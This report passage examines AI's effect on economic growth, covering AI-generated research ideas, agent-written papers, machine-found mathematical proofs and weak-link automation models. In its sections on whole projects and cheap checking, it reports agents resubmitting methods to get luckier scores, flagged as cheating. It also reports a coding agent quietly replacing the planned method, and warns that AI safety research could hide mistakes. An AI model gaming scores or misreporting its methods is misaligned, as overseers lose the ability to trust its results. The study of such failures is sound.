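Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018) built a model in which a research team has access to only part of human knowledge and gets worse at this filtering as the number of combinations grows, so progress slows but never stops. AI can help by giving the team access to more knowledge and by predicting which combinations will work, but Agrawal et al. doubt that any AI could keep up with the growing number of combinations indefinitely. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* notes that 266 ideas have about 10^80 possible combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, and that the US patent office sorts inventions into more than 150,000 subclasses.

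Good prediction doesn't require checking every combination, which would be impossible with numbers this large. A chain of 100 amino acids can have about 10^130 different sequences, yet AI systems predict the shapes of many proteins well after learning from a tiny fraction of them. Prediction depends on whether the patterns a system has learned still hold for combinations unlike any it has seen.

The search example shows how much prediction can help. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 candidate molecules, with exponentially distributed quality averaging 1, and can test only 100. If it picks them at random, the best will have an expected quality of 5.2. A perfect predictor would find the best of all 10,000, with an expected quality of 9.8. Real predictors would fall in between. If quality were instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, even perfect prediction would raise the result only from 0.99 to 0.9999.

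Firms might also choose less ambitious combinations than AI makes possible. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. Distant combinations fail more often but are worth more when they succeed, and AI helps most with the distant ones. A successful firm earns monopoly profits until a rival overtakes it, which may happen sooner because AI helps rivals too and a distant combination gives them more to build on.

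In the baseline simulation, firms attempt more distant combinations until AI does about 80% of research tasks, then shift back towards nearer ones. Knowledge growth keeps rising because discoveries become more frequent. In another simulation, distant discoveries are more valuable, open up more opportunities for rivals and attract more new firms. Firms then start to shift back when AI does about 25% of tasks, and automation beyond about 70% slows knowledge growth.

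Bazzichi and colleagues chose these parameter values for illustration rather than estimating them from data. In their model, more automation leads firms to retreat to nearer ideas only if distant discoveries give rivals more opportunities than near ones do. Since the cause is commercial, a publicly funded laboratory would have less reason to retreat.

### Physical ceilings

The laws of physics cap the performance of many single technologies, as in the top row of the table, and better researchers, human or machine, would only reach those caps sooner. A heat engine that takes in heat at 600°C and releases it at 27°C cannot turn more than 66% of that heat into work. No lamp can produce more than 683 lumens of visible light per watt. An old filament bulb produces about 15 and a good LED more than 150, so lighting has already improved by a factor of ten and can improve by less than a factor of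 five more.

Growth can continue past a ceiling if people find a different way to meet the same need, or invent a new product. Paul Romer answered the fear of running out of ideas by arguing that there are vastly many possible ones. Charles Jones recounts Romer's example that the ingredients in a child's chemistry set can form more combinations than there are atoms in the universe. When Romer presented such calculations at a seminar, the economist George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most of the combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream", possible to make but not worth having.

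Akerlof's objection is that a vast number of untried combinations does not guarantee that any of them is much better than what people already use. In the top row of the table, even the best of a million draws does not exceed 1. But that row covers only one quality of one product. A smartphone did not have to be a better telephone by any measure that telephone engineers used in 1950, and it could not be built until radio and semiconductors existed. Machines could reach the ceiling on every existing technology and still sustain growth if they kept finding valuable new products and could distinguish them, at a reasonable cost, from unappealing combinations like chicken ice cream.

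## Can AI systems do creative research?

It takes judgement to recognise that an idea such as chicken ice cream is bad before anyone makes it, and many people doubt that machines have any. But judgement is only part of research. A researcher chooses a question, forms a hypothesis, designs a test, carries it out and judges the result. For example, a doctor might ask why a drug fails in some patients, guess that a gene is responsible, plan a comparison of patients with and without the gene, run it, and decide whether the difference is real and worth reporting. So far AI systems have been most dependable at carrying out tests, and their record at the other stages depends heavily on the field.

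### Ideas before and after testing

Two linked experiments in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with text, provide controlled evidence on AI-generated hypotheses. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 NLP researchers to write one research idea each. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large language model (LLM) from Anthropic, produced ideas on the same topics. An LLM then rewrote all the ideas in one style to hide which were machine-generated, and 79 experts scored them without knowing their origin.

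The experts wrote 298 reviews. AI ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and human ideas 4.84, a gap too large to be chance. AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that gap could easily be chance. The researchers probably didn't submit their best ideas. Of the 49, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the researchers ranked their submissions only in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

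For the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ones, assigned at random and without labels. Each spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, and 58 experts reviewed the papers blind. The table gives the average scores out of 10 for the same 43 ideas.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
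|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell far more than those for the human ideas on every measure. The human ideas finished ahead, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their initial advantage when they were carried out, but it doesn't establish whether the human ideas were better.

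Both experiments tested the ideas of a 2024 model, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The finding that an idea's score before the work poorly predicted its score afterwards may hold for longer. It suggests that even experts struggle to pick good ideas by reading them. AI judges did no better. When asked to tell the best quarter of ideas from the worst, where guessing gets half right, experts agreed with each other 56% of the time, and the best AI judge agreed with them 53% of the time. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which LLM reviewers concentrated on technical validity and gave novelty less attention than experts did.

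The laboratory in the previous section could nearly double the quality of its best molecule with a perfect predictor. A judge that is right 53% of the time would provide hardly any of that gain. Producing more candidates didn't help much either, because only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the system wrote per topic were distinct.

### Whole projects

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take a machine-learning project from idea to paper with little human help. The work was done by AI agents, which are AI systems that can act on a computer, for instance by writing and running code. Three attempts failed. In one, the coding agent hit its time limits after completing 1% of a training run. It then replaced the planned method with a simpler, standard one, so the experiment no longer tested the original idea.

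The fourth attempt produced a paper that passed review at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions. People still chose which ideas to pursue and toned down the paper's claims.

Those agents ran on 2025 models. By the summer of 2026, engineering was no longer the main obstacle. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that LLMs adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to build a detector that warns when new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. The agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus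 computing power for experiments. Researchers who had spent months on the same questions for the original papers then graded the results.

The graders gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, which the graders said resembled their own early approaches. The agents also did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments, but they designed tests poorly. They tested their ideas on small datasets, often artificial or hand-picked, and dropped the most ambitious ones as soon as a weak experiment failed. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and, with about 110 hours left, wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

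The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer for feedback. In fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's software. The model found a better dataset but again contributed nothing new, and it used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

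Two questions are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. But the results did not simply confirm the expectations of the team's collaborators, since nine of the 11 who answered the question before the experiment wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck on engineering errors.

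Economics provides a much larger sample of AI research, but with weaker checking. David Yanagizawa-Drott of the University of Zurich runs a project in which AI agents use public data to estimate the effects of government policies. According to a 2026 Economist article republished by the Hindustan Times, he and a colleague had an AI verifier check 1,000 of the resulting papers. The verifier found errors in all of them, including a severe error in 842.

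The Economist also worked with Refine, a company that verifies research, to check 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals. One in ten had a serious error. The gap between 84% and 10% exaggerates the difference between machines and people, because the journals had already rejected most weak papers. The checks also differed, since a person reviewed the serious errors in the human papers.

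Other studies in the same article suggest where the AI papers go wrong. Benjamin Kohler and colleagues gave AI systems the raw data and method descriptions from 48 social-science papers and asked them to reproduce the results. Where the AI's results differed from the original, the human researchers were at fault about as often as the AI, and more often than the AI when the model was better. Another study compared papers from the Zurich project with published ones and found that they differed mostly in their ideas. AI systems seem to do well when people supply the question and the design, which matches what Kirgis and colleagues saw.

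Michele Zampa of the Geneva Graduate Institute had an AI referee grade 981 AI papers and 41 human ones. The AI papers scored higher in crowded fields with a large literature, while the human papers scored equally well in every field. If this pattern holds up, the burden of knowledge is reversed for AI, because more past work makes it better at research. The finding needs confirmation from human experts, since the referee was itself an AI system.

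### Mathematics

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. The mathematician who keeps the list explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The mathematician Terence Tao thought AI would be most immediately useful for chores such as literature searches, rather than for the hardest problems.

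Less than a year later, OpenAI announced an answer to one of the hardest open problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This is enough to settle the prize problem as the institute wrote it, but it leaves open whether a flow can break down without an outside force.

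About 10,000 agents worked on the successful attempt at once. They ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI calls "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", its strongest public model, and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI's researchers still made several of the important choices. They started the attempt because of a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They told some groups of agents to look for a proof that fluids stay smooth and others to look for a breakdown. When the agents solved the Euler problem, a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also passed useful findings between groups.

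The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, who had solved a version of the Euler problem. It may have helped more than it seems, since knowing that a problem is solvable is a good reason to keep trying. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI learned of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release. It says anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out.

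According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to theirs. This dispute affects how much of the hypothesis stage can be credited to the machines, but not whether the proof is correct. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the concern that researchers may no longer feel safe using AI companies' tools on unpublished work.

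A computer has checked the proof using Lean, a programming language in which software can verify every step of a mathematical argument. Human checking of the 166-page paper takes longer. In September, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News that he did not think anyone had completely verified it (*AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). The Lean check is still strong evidence, because people mainly need to confirm that the statement in the code matches the original problem, which is a much smaller job than reading the whole proof.

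On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, which cover 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The ratio of about one published group for every 11 problems isn't a success rate, because OpenAI left out results it judged less significant. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of the results came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Few of them therefore needed the elaborate steering that went into Navier–Stokes.

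These results have had uneven scrutiny. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main ones come with a Lean version. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that within a day or so, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. OpenAI attributes the corrections to its own audit, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. The withdrawals and revisions affect 2.4% of the manuscripts, and that share could rise because mathematicians have yet to examine many of the others closely. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs without a Lean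 version.

### Research with a score to beat

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten faults to reduce in small AI models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Three to five public tests supplied a score for each fault. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, receive a score and post the result for the others to build on.

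For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the agents could learn from every score, whereas the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results. The agents' best method was also the best of about 150, so part of its lead was probably luck. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, whose model powered the agents.

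On all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen, so luck does not explain the whole improvement. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well, so these agents did not need human hypotheses for faults that people had already defined and learned to measure.

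### Is cheap checking the explanation?

AI has had its clearest successes where a computer can check the answer. The previous section's search model suggests why checking would matter. If the quality of ideas follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the best of 1,000 ideas has an expected quality of 7.5. But if nobody can tell which ideas are better, a system has to pick one at random, and the expected quality stays at 1 however many ideas it produces.

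The most useful comparison is between the two studies that relied on Claude Opus 4.8. The model beat experienced researchers' ideas within hours when it had a score to improve, but failed after six days when it had an open question. A difference in the model's general ability can't explain these results, but other differences between the studies might. Chen's agents could finish an experiment in half an hour, had many attempts, and had to beat one-off ideas, while the agents in the other study had to meet the standard of a leading conference.

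The Navier–Stokes proof fits less neatly. Lean did not obviously guide the search, since the agents found the proof first and GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. But agents can check each step of a proof informally as they go, and this may be what matters.

The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could also check their work easily, using AI reviews that identified many of the real problems. But an agent that receives its tenth "weak reject" still doesn't know what to try next, whereas a score that rises from 20 to 23 after a small change gives it a direction to follow. The AI reviewers may also have been less discerning than they seemed. Both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

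Checking research also takes some creativity. Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University found that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw in an economic theory paper but cannot yet reliably replace the person who suspects it.

Missing data could be another explanation. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who used GPT-5 Pro on Erdős problems, observed that models relied too heavily on existing methods. They noted that mathematicians seldom publish explanations of why the obvious approach fails, so models have little to learn from. Machine-learning papers probably leave out such explanations too, which would help explain why the agents handled dead ends so badly. If missing data is the cause, records of failed projects might help even where checking still takes a lot of resources.

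When results are easy to check, an agent can try so many methods that one eventually gets a good score by luck. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods in the alignment study for cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score. Economists face the same problem when an agent can analyze a dataset in hundreds of ways until a result looks significant. Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres calculate that a paper by an AI agent would need about 7,000 robustness checks to provide as much assurance as 50 do for a paper by a human.

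Where no good check exists, errors may go unnoticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that AI systems could produce safety research that convinces both people and other AI systems but contains the same hidden mistakes throughout. The economics papers show how easily this could happen, since they look like ordinary research but most contain a severe error.

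Overall, the evidence supports a modified version of the explanation. AI does best where checks are accurate, take little time or money, and show whether an attempt is getting closer to a solution. Much of mathematics and software meets these conditions, as do the parts of AI research that aim to raise a score. Choosing a worthwhile question doesn't meet them, because the question's value may take years to become clear.

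### Does it matter whether machines are creative?

Doubts about machine creativity are older than computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's proposed Analytical Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), the mathematician Roger Penrose drew on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He argued that mathematicians can see that some of these statements are true, so their understanding must involve something no computer program can reproduce.

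Penrose's claim is about understanding, so a machine-made proof does not refute it. But the Navier–Stokes proof counts against using such arguments to conclude that computers would never settle deep open questions. The OpenAI researchers chose the problem and steered the search, but none of them knew the steps that would produce the proof. Even if the general method came from Buckmaster and Alpöge, the agents had to turn it into a complete proof that passed a computer's check.

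A more modest objection is that LLMs only recombine what people have already written. Some evidence from the alignment study supports this. Within each fault, the agents mostly settled on the method that dominated the literature, and for sycophancy 98% of their proposals used the same basic approach. But most human inventions also combine old ideas, as the patent record in the previous section shows. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel, the judge rated the winning method for sycophancy as more novel than the human ideas. The value of this novelty was unpredictable. In a wider audit of behaviour, the novel method for sycophancy did worse than the conventional one, but for another fault, power seeking, the novel method did much better.

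The objection is stronger when it concerns choosing the question. People chose the problems in the Navier–Stokes work, the alignment study and the two NeurIPS projects. The October manuscripts could be an exception. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and they suspect the model did. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, a machine has already posed and solved research problems that specialists find interesting.

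These objections matter for economic growth only if something missing from machine thought makes discoveries rarer or less valuable, as the rejected papers suggest it still does for open-ended questions. The idea production function counts ideas and has no term for the thinking behind them. A cheaper battery lowers costs whether its designer had a flash of insight or tried a million recipes.

This reply works better for a single idea than for a long chain of them. The exponent φ depends on how much each discovery helps with the next, and mathematicians value a proof partly for the techniques that others can take from it. Some of the new manuscripts may offer few such techniques. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.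 A correct result that nobody can follow adds to the stock of knowledge once but does little to help later human research.

Machines might be able to build on such results even if people cannot. OpenAI tried this when it gave its agents' Euler solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. It is unclear how much the Euler solution helped, because the final proof resembled Buckmaster and Alpöge's method, and OpenAI says the Euler solution had used a completely different one.

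## What happens if some tasks still need people or take real time?

In most of the projects in the previous section, AI systems did nearly all the work and people kept a small part, usually choosing the problem. AI may stay at that stage for a long time, in research and elsewhere. How fast technology then grows depends on how much the remaining human tasks limit everything else.

### More machines or more automated tasks

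*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) models an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks from people, both in making goods and in finding ideas. As Jones and Tonetti describe it, neither machines nor people get better at a given task. Growth comes from building more machines and giving them more of the tasks.

More machines do much less for output than more automated tasks. Let β be the share of tasks that machines do, K the number of machines and L the number of workers, and suppose a machine equals one worker at any task it can do. With σ = 0.5, output is

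Y = 1/(β²/K + (1−β)²/L)

With 100 machines and one worker, output is 3.96 if the machines do half of the tasks. Ten times as many machines would raise it only to 4.00. If the original 100 machines could do three-quarters of the tasks, output would be 14.7, because the worker could concentrate on the remaining quarter.

In this model, automation can continue for a century without speeding up growth. If machines take on 1% of the remaining tasks each year and investment keeps pace, output per worker grows steadily at about 2% a year. The tasks already automated make up a shrinking share of the economy. Farm machinery, for example, made food so cheap that rich countries spend little of their income on it, and most of their workers now have jobs that are harder to mechanise. Economists call this shift towards slowly improving work Baumol's cost disease. Aghion, Jones and Jones conclude that growth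 may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential but hard to improve.

The same formula can describe research, with R in place of Y. If people must always do a fixed share of research tasks, R is proportional to the number of people doing them, even with unlimited machines. Only full automation of both research and production removes that limit, and growth can then become explosive.

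### What past automation contributed

In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines and people can improve at different rates, and a firm automates a task once a machine can do it as cheaply as a person. Suppose a clerk costs $30 an hour and processes ten forms an hour, or $3 per form, while a computer system costs $60 an hour. The firm switches when the system reaches 20 forms an hour. Switching saves nothing at first, because both then cost $3 per form. The firm gains later, as the system improves. When the system reaches 40 forms an hour, each form costs $1.50, while a clerk still processing ten an hour would cost $3 per form.

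Growth in TFP therefore has two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + (capital's share of income) × (machines' lead)

Jones and Tonetti estimate that in US private business from 1950 to 2023, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. They estimate that people's own improvement and all other sources of productivity together contributed at most −0.1% a year. Since capital received 35% of income on average, machines' faster improvement accounts for essentially all of the 1.2% annual growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

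They then calculate that if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of later TFP growth would have disappeared. The automated tasks would have become so cheap that further improvement hardly mattered, and people would still have been doing everything else. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed at least half of later growth in retail, software and motor vehicles, but as little as 20% in computers and electronics, where productivity also rose quickly for other reasons.

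No statistics record which tasks firms automated in which year, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 or more essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so they took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

The 87% depends heavily on the estimated rate of automation. To find the baseline, Jones and Tonetti start with the growth in labour's effective productivity, 2.3% a year, and subtract the part due to automation, 1.7% divided by (1 − σ). With σ = 0.3, that part is 2.4%, so nothing remains. If the true rate of automation were half ChatGPT's estimate, the baseline could be as high as 1.1%, and the smallest lead consistent with the data would drop from 3.6 points to 0.1. Automation might then explain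 almost none of the growth. Jones and Tonetti publish this check and plan to repeat the ChatGPT exercise many times to see how consistent its answers are.

National statistics give some support to their account. Machines have improved since 1950, yet the measured productivity of capital as a whole in US private business fell by 1% a year. Alwyn Young (2025) had already found the same pattern with somewhat different data. This fall is hard to explain with a model that has no tasks, but you would expect it in the task model if firms kept spreading their machines over more and more tasks.

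### Where the value of σ comes from

Jones and Tonetti assume σ = 0.3. Economists' estimates of how easily capital and labour replace each other are nearly always below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many such studies that favours 0.3, and recent papers with estimates from 0.4 to 0.7. Firms can replace labour with capital partly by automating new tasks, so these estimates should be higher than the elasticity between tasks.

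They also point to spending on computers. A chip now has tens of millions of times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their income on it. That share rose from 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s, but it has since fallen to 3.0%. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as it would if σ were below 1.

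This is reasonable evidence that σ is below 1 in the economy as a whole. It is much weaker evidence about whether σ is 0.3 or 0.7, and none of it measures substitution between research tasks.

### Infinite productivity in part of the economy

The exact value matters a great deal for what AI can do. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at a group of tasks that now accounts for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes. Total output follows the rule

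Y^((σ−1)/σ) = (term for the automated tasks) + (term for all other tasks)

and each term's share of the total equals its share of costs. When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the term for the automated tasks falls to zero as their output becomes infinite. What remains is 1 − s of the original total. Solving for output gives

new output ÷ old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table shows the result for three groups of tasks, with output starting at 1.

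| Tasks with infinite productivity | Share of costs | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work | 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.38 |
| All but the hardest tasks | 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so with σ = 0.5 an infinite supply of it would raise output by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti assume cognitive work earns half of all labour income, or a third of GDP. An infinite supply of cognitive work would raise output by 19% with σ = 0.3 (they print 18%) and by 238% with σ = 0.75. Two people could therefore agree about what AI will be able to do and still disagree widely about its economic effect, only because they assume different values of σ.

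The formula also leaves out a large effect, because it assumes that the people who used to do the automated tasks do nothing afterwards. The table therefore shows the gains before anyone changes jobs. If those people and their equipment could all move to the remaining tasks and be equally useful there, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1−s). The gain from automating cognitive work at σ = 0.3 would then be 78% instead of 19%, and in the bottom row output would rise 72-fold instead of 3.6-fold. Real gains would fall somewhere in between, since not every accountant can become a nurse and some equipment can't be used for other tasks.

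Even the 72-fold gain is a one-time rise in output. If people must always do the last 5% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. That would be a slowdown in this report's sense, although the economy would be far richer.

### Two simulated futures

To estimate the timing of this process, Jones and Tonetti simulated an economy in which better technology leads to more automation, and the resulting larger economy can fund more research. The idea production function has λ = 1 and φ = −2, the values that Bloom and colleagues' data imply. In the 29 March 2026 version of the paper, they ran the model at two speeds.

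In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern, and machines keep the 3.6-point lead they have had in private business. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, income per person is 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth.

In the other case, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in computers and electronics, with a lead of 9.5 points. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model no longer applies by then.

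At each speed, Jones and Tonetti tried three assumptions about the distant future: machines eventually do every task, people keep 3% of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If people keep 3%, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve, which they chose by introspection. At the slower speed, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years, with growth rising in all of them. An economy heading for a permanent slowdown could therefore speed up for most of a century, and nobody could tell from the growth figures that the slowdown was coming.

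The projected dates have changed a lot between versions. According to *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a talk that the two economists gave in February 2026, before they added the faster simulation, full automation would bring infinite income in about two centuries. In the March version, growth in the fast case reached just under 10% by 2040. By May, the figure was 13% in the slides for Jones's talk at Stanford. Jones and Tonetti (2026) issued a further version, *Past Automation and Future AI*, through the National Bureau of Economic Research in November. The general pattern has changed less than the dates, with growth accelerating slowly at first and becoming very fast only after machines have taken over nearly all the weak links.

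Charles Jones makes a broader case for this view in his 2026 essay. He also considers whether AI might only keep growth from falling, as earlier inventions may have done. But he thinks growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates almost all weak links.

Jones has since joined Anthropic, an AI company. According to a note in a Chinese translation of the essay, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), Anthropic approached him when the essay was already in proof, and he has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of the company since 30 June 2026. He works at the Anthropic Institute, which his Stanford research institute, SIEPR, describes as Anthropic's research arm.

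### Weak links and failures

Weak links limit gains and magnify losses. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports two of Jones and Tonetti's results for tasks worth 1% of GDP. If the tasks become ten times as productive, output rises by less than 1%. If they become a tenth as productive, output falls by 68% before anyone can adjust. The weak-link model gives a 68% fall when σ is 0.2, but 39% when it is 0.3 and 8% when it is 0.5, so Jones and Tonetti seem to have lowered σ since March. A lower σ would make the gains from partial automation smaller still, as the table shows.

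In practice, firms would rush people and money to a broken link, so losses on this scale would probably not last. The difference between gains and losses still affects timing, because an attacker needs to break only one link, while the benefits of AI have to wait for the other weak links to improve. Jones warns in his essay that the harm may arrive sooner than the benefits, for example if someone uses an AI that is superhuman at software to attack banks or a virology laboratory.

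### Bottlenecks inside research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) applies the same reasoning about cost shares to research itself. Suppose AI takes over tasks that make up half the cost of research, and σ is 0.3. Even infinite productivity at those tasks would raise effective research effort by only 35%. A tenfold improvement would already raise it by 34%, so further progress in AI would add almost nothing unless it let machines do more of the tasks.

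The effect on technology is even smaller. With λ = 1 and φ = −2, a permanent 35% rise in research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 10%. If all the researchers whose work AI took over moved to the remaining tasks, research effort would be 2.7 times as high and technology would end up 39% higher.

Some research tasks are slow because they depend on the physical world, whoever does them. In *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with Mounk, the economist gives the example of cancer drugs. AI could suggest any number of compounds, but each would still need years of clinical trials and regulatory approval. Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test. Instant discovery would cut the total from ten years to seven, and even a much better AI system couldn't cut it further without changing the tests.

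A delay of this kind is less damaging than a shortage of people, though. If a trial takes seven years but companies can run ten times as many trials at once, ten times as many drugs will arrive after the first seven years. The number of trials is limited by patients, doctors and money, and an economy can expand at least some of these. The delay does more harm when each step depends on the result of the previous one. If a field has to finish one seven-year trial before it can design the next, it can complete only 14 rounds in a century. Even if each round doubled the quality of treatment, which would be extraordinary, quality would grow by only about 10% a year.

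Researchers can also shorten some tests. Better drug candidates would allow smaller trials, because a drug with twice the effect needs roughly a quarter as many patients to show that it works. But a trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years. Researchers could avoid that wait if they found an earlier sign that reliably predicts survival, but they would need long trials to establish that it does. Much of AI research has no comparable wait. The agents in the alignment study could finish an experiment in half an hour, although they still needed computing power, which could become a bottleneck.

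### How firm are the weak links?

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept that bottlenecks exist but doubt that they will last as long as the model implies. Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that inventors would concentrate on whatever is holding the economy back, because improving it would pay best. In the model, by contrast, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, and nobody can aim research at a particular bottleneck.

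Coey's criticism is fair, but the strong incentive to save expensive labour isn't new. Hospitals, schools and builders have had it for a century, and they remain weak links. The historical data already reflect how well inventors targeted weak links in that time, so Coey's point changes the forecast only if AI makes targeting more effective than it used to be. It might, since a system that can learn many kinds of work could be applied to a bottleneck without a separate invention for each task.

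Coey also proposes adding "digital workers" to the model, meaning AI systems that do a person's job and that firms can multiply through investment. This would change the model less than it seems to, because its machines can already fully replace people at a task and investment already increases their number. The effect of digital workers depends on how soon they can do the tasks that people still do, and adding a term for them doesn't determine that.

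Another of Coey's suggestions is stronger. In the model, either a person or a machine does each task alone. If they shared the hardest tasks, better machines would help people improve faster than the assumed 0.5% a year. That rate sets long-run growth if people keep some tasks for ever, so the eventual slowdown is only as certain as the 0.5% guess. If nurses with AI assistants became 2% more productive every year, growth need never fall below 2%.

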